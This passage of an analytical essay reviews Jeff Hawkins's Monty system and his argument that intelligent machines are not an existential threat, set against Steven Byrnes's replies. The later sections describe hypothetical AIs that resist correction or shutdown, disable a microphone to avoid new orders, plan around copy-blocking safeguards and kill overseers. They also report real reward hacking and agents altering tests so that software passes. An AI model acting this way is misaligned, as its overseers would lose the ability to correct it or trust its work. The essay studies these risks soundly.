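The learning-in-sequence test also needs a stronger baseline. Monty gives each object its own model, so learning a mug cannot damage its model of a spoon. Leadholm and colleagues argue that Monty's growing memory is not the main reason for its success, since it had only about 4 million parameters after learning all 77 objects, compared with the transformer's 86 million. But a pretrained network could also store its description of each labelled view and compare new images with those descriptions, without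 changing any weights. Comparing Monty with such a network would show whether reference frames help prevent forgetting or whether storing objects separately is enough.

Monty might become less efficient as it learns more. The computation it needs to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. If it knew as many objects as there were categories in the pretraining photographs, about 21,000, it would need about 270 times as much computation for each recognition as it does now. At its current rate of growth, its memory would reach about 1.1 billion parameters. Monty also learns individual objects, such as one particular mug, whereas an image classifier learns to recognise mugs in general.

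The project's publicity was less careful than the paper. The Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert* said that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers", although the pretrained Vision Transformer matched Monty at classification. In the same forum thread, a team member guessed that a single module should eventually hold models of 10 to 100 objects. The team plans to limit the resources this requires by merging similar models and reusing models of parts, but the version of Monty they tested used neither method.

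### What works and what is still planned

The Thousand Brains Project's *Capabilities of the System* divides the project's goals into those Monty already meets to some extent, those the team is working on, and those for later. As of May 2026, most of the capabilities that would make Monty a general system were in the last two groups.

| Capability | Project's status | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
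| Learning without labels | Partly working | Not tested in the 2025 paper |
| Objects made of parts | In progress | Team still choosing test data in September 2025 |
| Moving and changing objects | In progress | Proposed extension of the theory |
| Changing the world to reach a goal | In progress | Not tested in the 2025 paper |
| Abstract concepts | For later | Theory only |
| Language | For later | Theory only |

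Moving objects require new theory as well as new code. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* explains that the Thousand Brains Theory so far covers only the static structure of the world. Monty would have to learn changes such as a stapler opening and closing or a person's limbs moving during a run, and recognise them on objects it had not seen behave that way before. The team is also working on recognising categories, crumpled or bent objects, and familiar objects at new sizes.

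The Thousand Brains Project's work now extends beyond the simulator. Its video history, *The Legend of Monty* (2025), covers real-world testing, a robot hackathon and ultrasound. But all the accuracy figures in the 2025 paper come from simulated objects, and real scenes add clutter, poor lighting and imperfect depth cameras. The project's *Monty's Capabilities*, released in December 2025, presents essentially the same strengths as the paper.

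There is no known independent replication of the results. In January 2026, a user on the Thousand Brains Project's forum asked why Monty performed poorly on rotated characters from the Omniglot handwriting collection. Flat characters are a useful test for a system that relies on three-dimensional shape, though one forum question is weaker evidence than a benchmark. Other researchers have taken up the theory without testing Monty. *NeuroHex* (2026) proposes a hexagonal coordinate system for world models that keep learning, and credits Hawkins's reference frames as an influence.

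### The case against deep learning

Monty's results support the modest claim that explicit object models and movement help a system learn shapes from few examples. Hawkins makes a much larger claim about deep learning. A chapter of *A Thousand Brains* is titled "Why There Is No 'I' in AI", and Life with Machines' *AI Isn't Intelligent* summarises Hawkins's view of deep learning as "fancy pattern matching". After ChatGPT launched, Hawkins told Sima, in *'AI will not destroy humanity'*, that chatbots know only the statistics of text. People learn by moving about, touching things and seeing what happens. A chatbot that cannot do this, Hawkins said, "will forever be limited in what it can do".

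Hawkins bases his case against deep learning on how a system stores knowledge. Reference frames let a brain predict the result of a movement it has never made. A network trained on text learns which words tend to follow others, and Hawkins doubts that this can produce the same understanding. Leadholm and colleagues make a related argument about vision. Deep networks tend to classify objects by texture more than shape, and they often fail on images that differ from their training data.

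Continual learning is another part of the case. Deep networks usually learn from shuffled examples, but an animal might find one kind of fruit all week and another kind the next. It has to learn about the second without forgetting the first. The Thousand Brains Project also objects to how much power and training data deep learning needs, and its *2026 and Beyond* (2025) includes low power and minimal training data among the principles the project takes from the neocortex.

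Not all of these criticisms imply that deep learning should be abandoned. In their 2024 white paper, Clay and colleagues call their approach "an alternative, complementary form of AI", which could be worthwhile even if language models reached AGI first. A Numenta opinion piece in Fortune (2023) argued for applying neuroscience to deep-learning models. Hawkins told Sima that he was not against limited forms of AI such as ChatGPT, and that Numenta had found ways to run language models with less money and energy. His stronger claim is that machines will have to work much like the brain to understand the world as people do.

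That position depends partly on how Hawkins defines intelligence. In the forum thread *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?*, he argues that people should judge intelligence by how a system works inside. A toaster and a laptop have different abilities, but both contain computers because both have a processor and memory. By analogy, an intelligent machine would be one that senses the world, moves its sensors, acts to achieve goals and stores knowledge in reference frames.

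By this definition, a language model without reference frames would not be intelligent however many hard problems it solved, so the definition cannot be used to predict which problems it will fail to solve. The analogy with computers is also incomplete. Any universal computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, so if we know a machine is universal, we can infer a lot about what it can do. Nobody has proved anything comparable about reference frames.

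### How the case stands in late 2026

Hawkins's claim that a chatbot can only "play back text based on what humans have written" has held up worst. Language models have now solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so they could not have copied the solutions from their training text. They also complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, by running code, reading the errors and trying something else.

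This work also weakens the argument from movement. In Hawkins's theory, movement can be mental, such as going from one idea to the next in a proof. A language model that explores a large program and responds to what it finds is doing something at least loosely similar. Hawkins could reply that children learn from action before language, whereas these models begin with text. Starting with text may explain why they need so much data, but they have still reached a very high level in mathematics and programming without first learning through physical action.

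The case against deep learning is stronger in robotics. Leadholm and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human-like sensorimotor abilities remained out of reach for deep learning, which has since progressed less dramatically in robotics than in mathematics. But deep networks can learn from movement. π0, a robot-control model that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, learned to fold laundry after training on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A robot that could learn a new tool from a few looks, as Monty learns objects, would be very useful, but Monty's developers would also have to show that it can pick the tool up and use it.

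The evidence on world models is mixed. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the pieces' positions from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its choice of moves changed to match. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such networks learn only surface statistics. But in 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on taxi routes in New York gave good directions even though its implied map contained impossible streets. Its directions became much less reliable when the researchers forced detours. Monty's explicit coordinates would prevent some errors of this kind, but Monty has not yet built a model of anything as complex as a city.

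Language models are still weak at continual learning. Companies usually fix a model's weights before releasing it. The model can use information in its current input or in notes from earlier sessions, but it does not build that information into its weights as a person builds up a skill. These substitutes have been good enough for much difficult work, which suggests that continual learning matters less for some kinds of intelligence than Hawkins supposed.

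The criticism of energy use is also valid, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts and a child learns to speak from far less language than a model needs. But this is mainly an argument about efficiency, and inefficiency would prevent deep learning from reaching AGI only if developers ran out of money, electricity or data first. Monty would be a better answer to the problem if it could learn thousands of objects and how to use them while still needing little energy and data.

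On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019, Hawkins predicted that machines would have human-like intelligence in less than 20 years if AI researchers adopted his account of the brain. He thought that finding the right framework was the hard part and that he had largely done it. Most AI researchers have not adopted it, and the rapid progress since then has come mainly from deep learning. AGI could therefore arrive before 2039 without showing that Hawkins was right about how to build it.

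The project's list of goals is a better guide to the brain-based route than the date. Language and abstract thought are still listed as later goals, and Hawkins expects them to follow from the same principles as object recognition. When the team took questions for the Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people asked how Monty would scale and plan, and how soon it would learn language. A contributor to the forum thread *The road to a Generally-Intelligent Monty?* noted that the team had described what a complete system should do in more detail than the components it would need.

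## Hawkins's argument that intelligent machines are not an existential threat, and the replies

Hawkins expects machines built on cortical principles to outdo people in many fields, but does not think they could end humanity. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins grants that people will use intelligent machines for weapons, propaganda and political control, but his argument addresses only whether the machines might decide on their own to destroy or subjugate humanity.

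The fullest reply came in 2021 from Steven Byrnes. He agrees with Hawkins that the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm and that engineers could copy it without centuries of further work, but he thinks a cortex-like machine could cause human extinction by accident. The two disagree about goals and control, so someone could accept all of Hawkins's theory of the brain and still side with either of them.

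### Intelligence as a map

Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can guide a trader or an army but has no goals of its own. He says hunger, fear and the desire to dominate come from the old brain, and that they evolved because animals with those drives left more offspring. A machine that copied only the neocortex, he argues, would have none of them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, he said such a machine might even be conscious without caring whether anyone switched it off.

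People who fear AI often point to the indigenous peoples whom better-armed invaders destroyed. Hawkins answers that the root cause was the invaders' greed and desire for dominance, and that introduced diseases killed more people than the invaders did directly. The point about disease weakens the point about greed, because it shows that something without emotions or human drives, such as the smallpox virus, can still be dangerous.

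Byrnes accepts that intelligence and motivation are separate, as do many others who worry about AI. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so a machine won't acquire good goals just by being very capable. The dispute is over what happens when engineers add goals, which they must do to make the machine useful. Hawkins wants robots to build a settlement on Mars, for example, and they would need that as a goal. On Fridman's podcast, he agreed that a working system needs goals and some sense of danger, and called adding these "a very interesting problem".

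Around the time the book came out, Hawkins said on Guy Kawasaki's *Remarkable People* podcast that giving machines their own drives would mean recreating other parts of the brain, and that "no one's doing that". But reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, does roughly the same job as those parts, and it was already decades old by then.

Engineers could perhaps leave the goals out and use the artificial cortex only to answer questions. Byrnes once found this attractive but came to doubt that such a system would be very capable. Solving a hard problem involves choosing which thoughts to pursue and when to give up on a dead end, and Byrnes suspects that brains learn those habits through reward. Byrnes also argues that people want robots that do things and would be hard to persuade to settle for a machine that only answers questions.

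### The part that judges plans

Byrnes starts from Hawkins's own description of a hungry animal. The old brain signals hunger, and the neocortex finds two routes to food, one of which crosses a field where tigers live. The thought of tigers makes the old brain release stress chemicals, and the animal rejects that route. Byrnes calls the part that evaluates plans the Judge. A Mars robot would also need a Judge, and someone would have to write the code for it.

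The Judge can't be a second full intelligence, because it would then need its own goals. Byrnes therefore assumes a fairly simple program that doesn't understand the world. Suppose the robot is building an oxygen machine and needs a lubricant for one of its gears. The Judge has no concept of a lubricant and begins with only a positive value for the finished colony. When the artificial cortex imagines an oxygen machine leading to a colony, the Judge stores a positive value for the pattern of activity that represents the oxygen machine. The value then spreads back in the same way to the gear and the lubricant. Something like this seems necessary for any machine that invents its own intermediate steps.

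Byrnes sees two ways for it to go wrong. In the first, outer misalignment, the programmers give the Judge the wrong aim. Byrnes imagines a company run by a machine whose Judge values only a higher share price, because the shareholders' lawyers insist on it. The machine makes good decisions for a year or two while it learns. Then it hacks the stock exchange to set the price to infinity, and kills anyone who might correct it. The example is extreme, but a simple program can only roughly approximate what people want, and a capable planner may find actions that satisfy the approximation without giving people what they want.

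In inner misalignment, the system's stored values drift away from the rating the Judge would give if it evaluated the results. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose old brain supplies his drives and whose book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart them. Hawkins praises birth control because it satisfies the desire for sex while preventing the reproduction that the desire evolved to bring about.

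This is the best argument in the exchange, because it uses Hawkins's own picture of the mind. Hawkins also writes of "intelligence and its desire to understand the world". If that desire comes from the neocortex, intelligence has a drive of its own and is not like a map. If it comes from old-brain drives that learning has reshaped, then learning can turn built-in drives against their original purpose. The example doesn't show how often this would happen in machines. Hawkins says the old brain usually wins, as when people eat cake they have resolved to avoid, and engineers can inspect and revise a machine's values in ways that evolution could not.

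The Judge might also be less simple than Byrnes assumes. One reader suggested using a neural network trained to recognise good and bad plans, which would need no goals of its own. Byrnes was open to the idea but didn't know what examples to train it on. Developers of language models now use something similar, a reward model that learns from people's ratings. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that training a system hard against such a model eventually makes the system's real performance worse, because it exploits the model's errors.

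### Brakes and other safeguards

Hawkins's second reason for confidence is that engineers will build safety features into intelligent machines. On Fridman's podcast, he compared these features to those in a car that obeys its driver until it detects an imminent collision, then ignores the driver and brakes.

Byrnes favours safeguards, especially while a machine is still learning and might do harm by accident. But an intelligent machine, unlike a car with brakes, may try to get around them. Suppose engineers add a module that blocks the machine from copying its source code. If the machine has a reason to copy itself, it will plan around the module, and it understands the world far better than the module does. Byrnes concludes that the safeguard will last only if the machine also wants to keep it, which again depends on giving the machine the right goals.

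The alternative is a barrier that no intelligence could break. Marcus Hutter and colleagues have described one with airtight chambers, laser interlocks and metal enclosures that block radio signals. It might work, but it is very different from an automatic brake, and a machine sealed inside it could not build anything on Mars. At a Numenta meeting in 2020, a participant proposed having a machine state its plans and wait for approval. Byrnes thought this would greatly reduce the risk if anyone knew how to guarantee that the machine's statements were complete and honest.

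Hawkins also relies on engineers' good sense. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris (2021), in *The Future of Intelligence*, questioned him about the alignment problem and the difference between bad outcomes and existential ones. According to a listener's account, *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand what was happening inside them, and that there would then be countless ways to stumble into disaster. Hawkins replied that people could make bad computers, just as they could make bad cars, "But we don't do that." The listener objected that this makes safety depend on social norms, which can collapse.

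The comparison with cars has another weakness. Manufacturers learned to make cars safer over decades in which many people died in crashes, and no single crash could have stopped them from learning more.

Hawkins told Fridman that Harris was relying on intuition, while he himself was relying on knowledge of how the machine would work. An artificial cortex could not give itself drives, just as a computer cannot add a register, one of its internal storage units, to itself, whatever software it runs. But fixed hardware does not make a computer's behaviour predictable, and Hawkins acknowledged that people write viruses that computer designers never intended. Similarly, knowing a machine's learning rule is not enough to predict what it will learn.

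### Ignoring orders and resisting control

The standard example of goal misalignment is a machine that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns all of Earth's resources into paper clips. Hawkins argues that such a disaster requires two improbable things: the machine must accept its first order but ignore every later one, and it must have enough resources to defeat all human efforts to stop it. He adds that nobody would design a self-driving car that refused to change its destination, locked the doors and disconnected the brake pedal.

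Hawkins had made the first point at the 2020 Numenta meeting, while discussing *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Hawkins found this hard to believe, since a person pursuing something can hear "please don't do that" and agree. His colleague Subutai Ahmad raised a different worry, that a machine obeying anyone who spoke to it would be very dangerous.

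Byrnes replied that a machine would follow a new objective once it had one, but that the danger comes earlier, while it still has the old one. Adapting an example of Russell's, Byrnes imagines a robot that wants only to fetch coffee and sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. The robot predicts that once it hears the request, it will want to fetch tea and the coffee will never arrive. Its Judge still values coffee, so it rejects that future and approves a plan to switch off the microphone, which leads to coffee. The robot would do this without fearing death or being programmed to ignore orders. Byrnes compares it to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece who would refuse brain surgery that removed the desire to write.

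Byrnes credits the general idea, called instrumental convergence, to the researcher Steve Omohundro. The idea is that machines with very different goals have the same reasons to stay switched on, keep their goals and acquire resources. Byrnes therefore says that designers would have to make a special effort to keep a machine from resisting them, whereas Hawkins says it would resist only if they made a special effort to build it that way.

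Byrnes also thought Hawkins had overstated Russell's argument, which applies only to machines that plan far ahead, know about themselves and their off switch, and can reason across many subjects. Monty has none of these abilities. The argument also doesn't apply to every goal, since a machine whose goal was to do whatever its overseer wanted would plausibly let the overseer switch it off. Russell's own remedy is a machine that is unsure what people want and so treats an attempt to stop it as useful information. Byrnes worries that installing such a goal may be gradual and error-prone, and that a machine with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction.

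One member of Numenta's forum answered that a truly general machine would understand too much to pursue a single goal blindly. Byrnes pointed out that broad understanding also helps in pursuing a single goal. For example, someone whose only ambition was to build intelligent machines would still learn about venture capital and management.

Hawkins argues that to threaten humanity, a machine would have to control most of the world's communications, production and transport. He adds that a machine could also use blackmail if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons, but that societies already refuse to give any one person that much power and can refuse machines too. This is sensible advice, because the danger does depend partly on what people connect machines to. But Hawkins also believes that a small group could design a virus that kills everyone. If so, a machine could threaten humanity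 without controlling most of the world's factories.

The two unlikely conditions are not independent either, because a machine that wanted to avoid being stopped would have a strong reason to seek resources. If each condition had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of both would be higher than the one in a hundred it would be if they were independent.

### The intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design even better ones, until people can no longer follow what is happening. Hawkins replies that intelligence is of little use without knowledge, and that most knowledge has to come from interacting with the world. Astronomers had to build a new kind of telescope and collect data for years to learn how common planets are around other stars, because no brain could have worked this out by thinking alone. Hawkins argues that a machine might run a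 million times faster than a brain, but it couldn't learn to fly a helicopter or run a chip factory a million times faster.

Hawkins also thinks no machine could surpass people at everything, because the list of human skills is too long and keeps changing. For example, if scientists discovered a new form of communication by experiment, they would know about it before any machine did.

This is a good argument against a machine becoming all-knowing overnight, but a much weaker one against a dangerous advance that takes a few years. Hawkins accepts that machines could learn mathematics much faster than people, and much of the work of improving AI is mathematics, programming and experiments inside computers. He also accepts that human experts would lose their lead if machines replaced all scientists, which is close to what the intelligence explosion scenario assumes.

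The argument is weaker still because machines can copy what they learn. In the chapter before the one on risk, Hawkins describes training a construction robot for years and then transferring what it has learned to a dozen identical robots, which human experts can't do. Only the first machine would need time to master a skill, since the others could copy it at once. A machine also doesn't have to be better than everyone at everything to be dangerous, as Hawkins's own example of a designed virus shows. In Byrnes's share-price story, the machine improves gradually and nobody notices.

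### Self-replication and human misuse

Hawkins does see self-replication as an existential danger in technology. He separates replication, motivation and intelligence, and calls intelligence the most benign of the three. He considers anything that can copy itself dangerous, whether or not it is intelligent. A natural virus could wipe out humanity, and a computer virus could bring down the internet. Machines that copied themselves could also evolve drives that nobody chose.

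When Fridman suggested that companies would find self-reproducing robots profitable, Hawkins said society would have to regulate them and should never create a self-replicating system. He doubted anyone would build a fully self-reproducing factory within a century, since it would have to mine its own materials and find its own energy. Software does not face this difficulty because it can spread to existing computers. A machine might also copy itself to make sure it finished its task, in line with instrumental convergence.

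As an example of misuse, Hawkins imagines tens of thousands of autonomous weapons operating without supervision, and he calls for enforceable international agreements like those on chemical weapons. He thinks that such abuses probably would not kill everyone, and that a ban on AI research would be hard to enforce and might deprive people of technology they need to survive. *Nothing to worry about in AGI* reports that Hawkins told Harris, "I do worry about it a lot". Hawkins and the people who fear AI therefore agree more than the label "existential risk" suggests.

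### Evidence from trained AI agents

Hawkins made these arguments before language models became capable agents, but researchers already knew that trained systems exploit flaws in how people score them. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. Similarly, some language-model agents told to make a piece of software pass its tests have altered the tests. Training these systems to do well at tasks was apparently enough to produce this behavior, without anyone going to great lengths to give them harmful motives.

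Such behaviour counts against Hawkins's claim that machines will misbehave only if their designers deliberately make them do so. It is much weaker evidence about whether intelligence alone produces drives, because developers had trained these systems to pursue goals. It is also far from an existential disaster. But present machines may fall short of catastrophe mainly because their abilities are limited, rather than because their goals or safeguards are sound. If so, Hawkins would be right that these machines are not an existential threat, but for a reason that will weaken as they become more capable.

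Language models are an imperfect guide to cortex-like machines. Monty chooses its movements by rules that its programmers wrote and can inspect, and it does not learn its goals through reward. Successors that kept this design might avoid some of the failures seen in language models. But Monty has only had to identify objects. A machine that ran a building site on Mars would have to invent and weigh thousands of intermediate goals, and Byrnes's problem would arise there whatever kind of network did the planning. Hawkins could object that language models aren't intelligent in his theory's sense, but machines can cause this kind of trouble without meeting that definition.

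### Human drives and the preservation of knowledge

Hawkins argues that humans are the greater danger, because the old brain's drives once threatened only neighbouring tribes, but the neocortex has since created technologies that let those drives damage the whole planet. The main example is population growth. The world's population rose from about three billion in 1960 to nearly eight billion, which Hawkins attributes largely to the old brain's desire for children. The book's remedy is to give every woman control over her own fertility. Hawkins's explanation for the growth is too simple, since average births per woman roughly halved over the same period, and populations grew partly because more children survived.

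The neocortex creates another danger because it can learn a false model of the world. False beliefs last longest when they concern things people can't observe directly, and when they come with reasons to ignore contrary evidence. Hawkins imagines an inaccurate history book that tells its readers to help fellow believers and to banish or kill anyone who rejects it. These instructions could help the book spread widely, however many errors it contained. Someone who expected a reward in another life might be willing to start a nuclear war.

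Some people hope to escape these dangers by joining their minds to computers. Hawkins thinks uploading a brain may never be feasible and would disappoint anyone who tried it. If a 35-year-old made a perfect digital copy of their brain, there would be two people, and the original would still grow old and die. Connecting a brain to a computer is more realistic, and a few dozen electrodes can already be enough to control a robot arm. But a full merger would need millions or billions of connections, and the merged person would still have a mortal body.

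Hawkins instead proposes a kind of estate planning for humanity. People would store their knowledge where it could outlast them, on Earth, in orbit or in deep space, and advertise it to other civilisations. One possible signal is a set of objects orbiting the Sun that block some of its light in a pattern that could not occur naturally. The objects could show for millions of years that intelligent beings had once lived here. Hawkins values knowledge over genes because genes have no purpose beyond making more copies of themselves, whereas knowledge of the universe is, as far as he knows, unique to humans on Earth and worth preserving even if humans die out.

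Intelligent machines would be the most active way to preserve human knowledge. Hawkins told Fridman that they could carry it where people can't travel and add to it, and he compared them to children who outlive their parents. He does not want humanity to die out, but would find some comfort in its extinction if such machines survived. Many people who worry about existential risk would consider that outcome the very catastrophe they fear, so part of the dispute is about values, and no discovery about the brain could settle that part.

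Hawkins's position seems to have changed little. According to a Siemens account of one talk, Hawkins said that machines will not evolve or replicate on their own, and that the reason to build them is to pass on human knowledge. A later interview on Daniel Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory* is titled *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*.

Hawkins's hope that intelligent machines could carry human knowledge between the stars is hard to reconcile with his argument about risk. Such a machine would have to protect itself for thousands of years, far from anyone who could correct it, and would probably have to build its own replacements as its parts wore out. Hawkins would then need to give it a lasting goal and the power to replicate, but his argument in *A Thousand Brains* depends on intelligent machines having neither.
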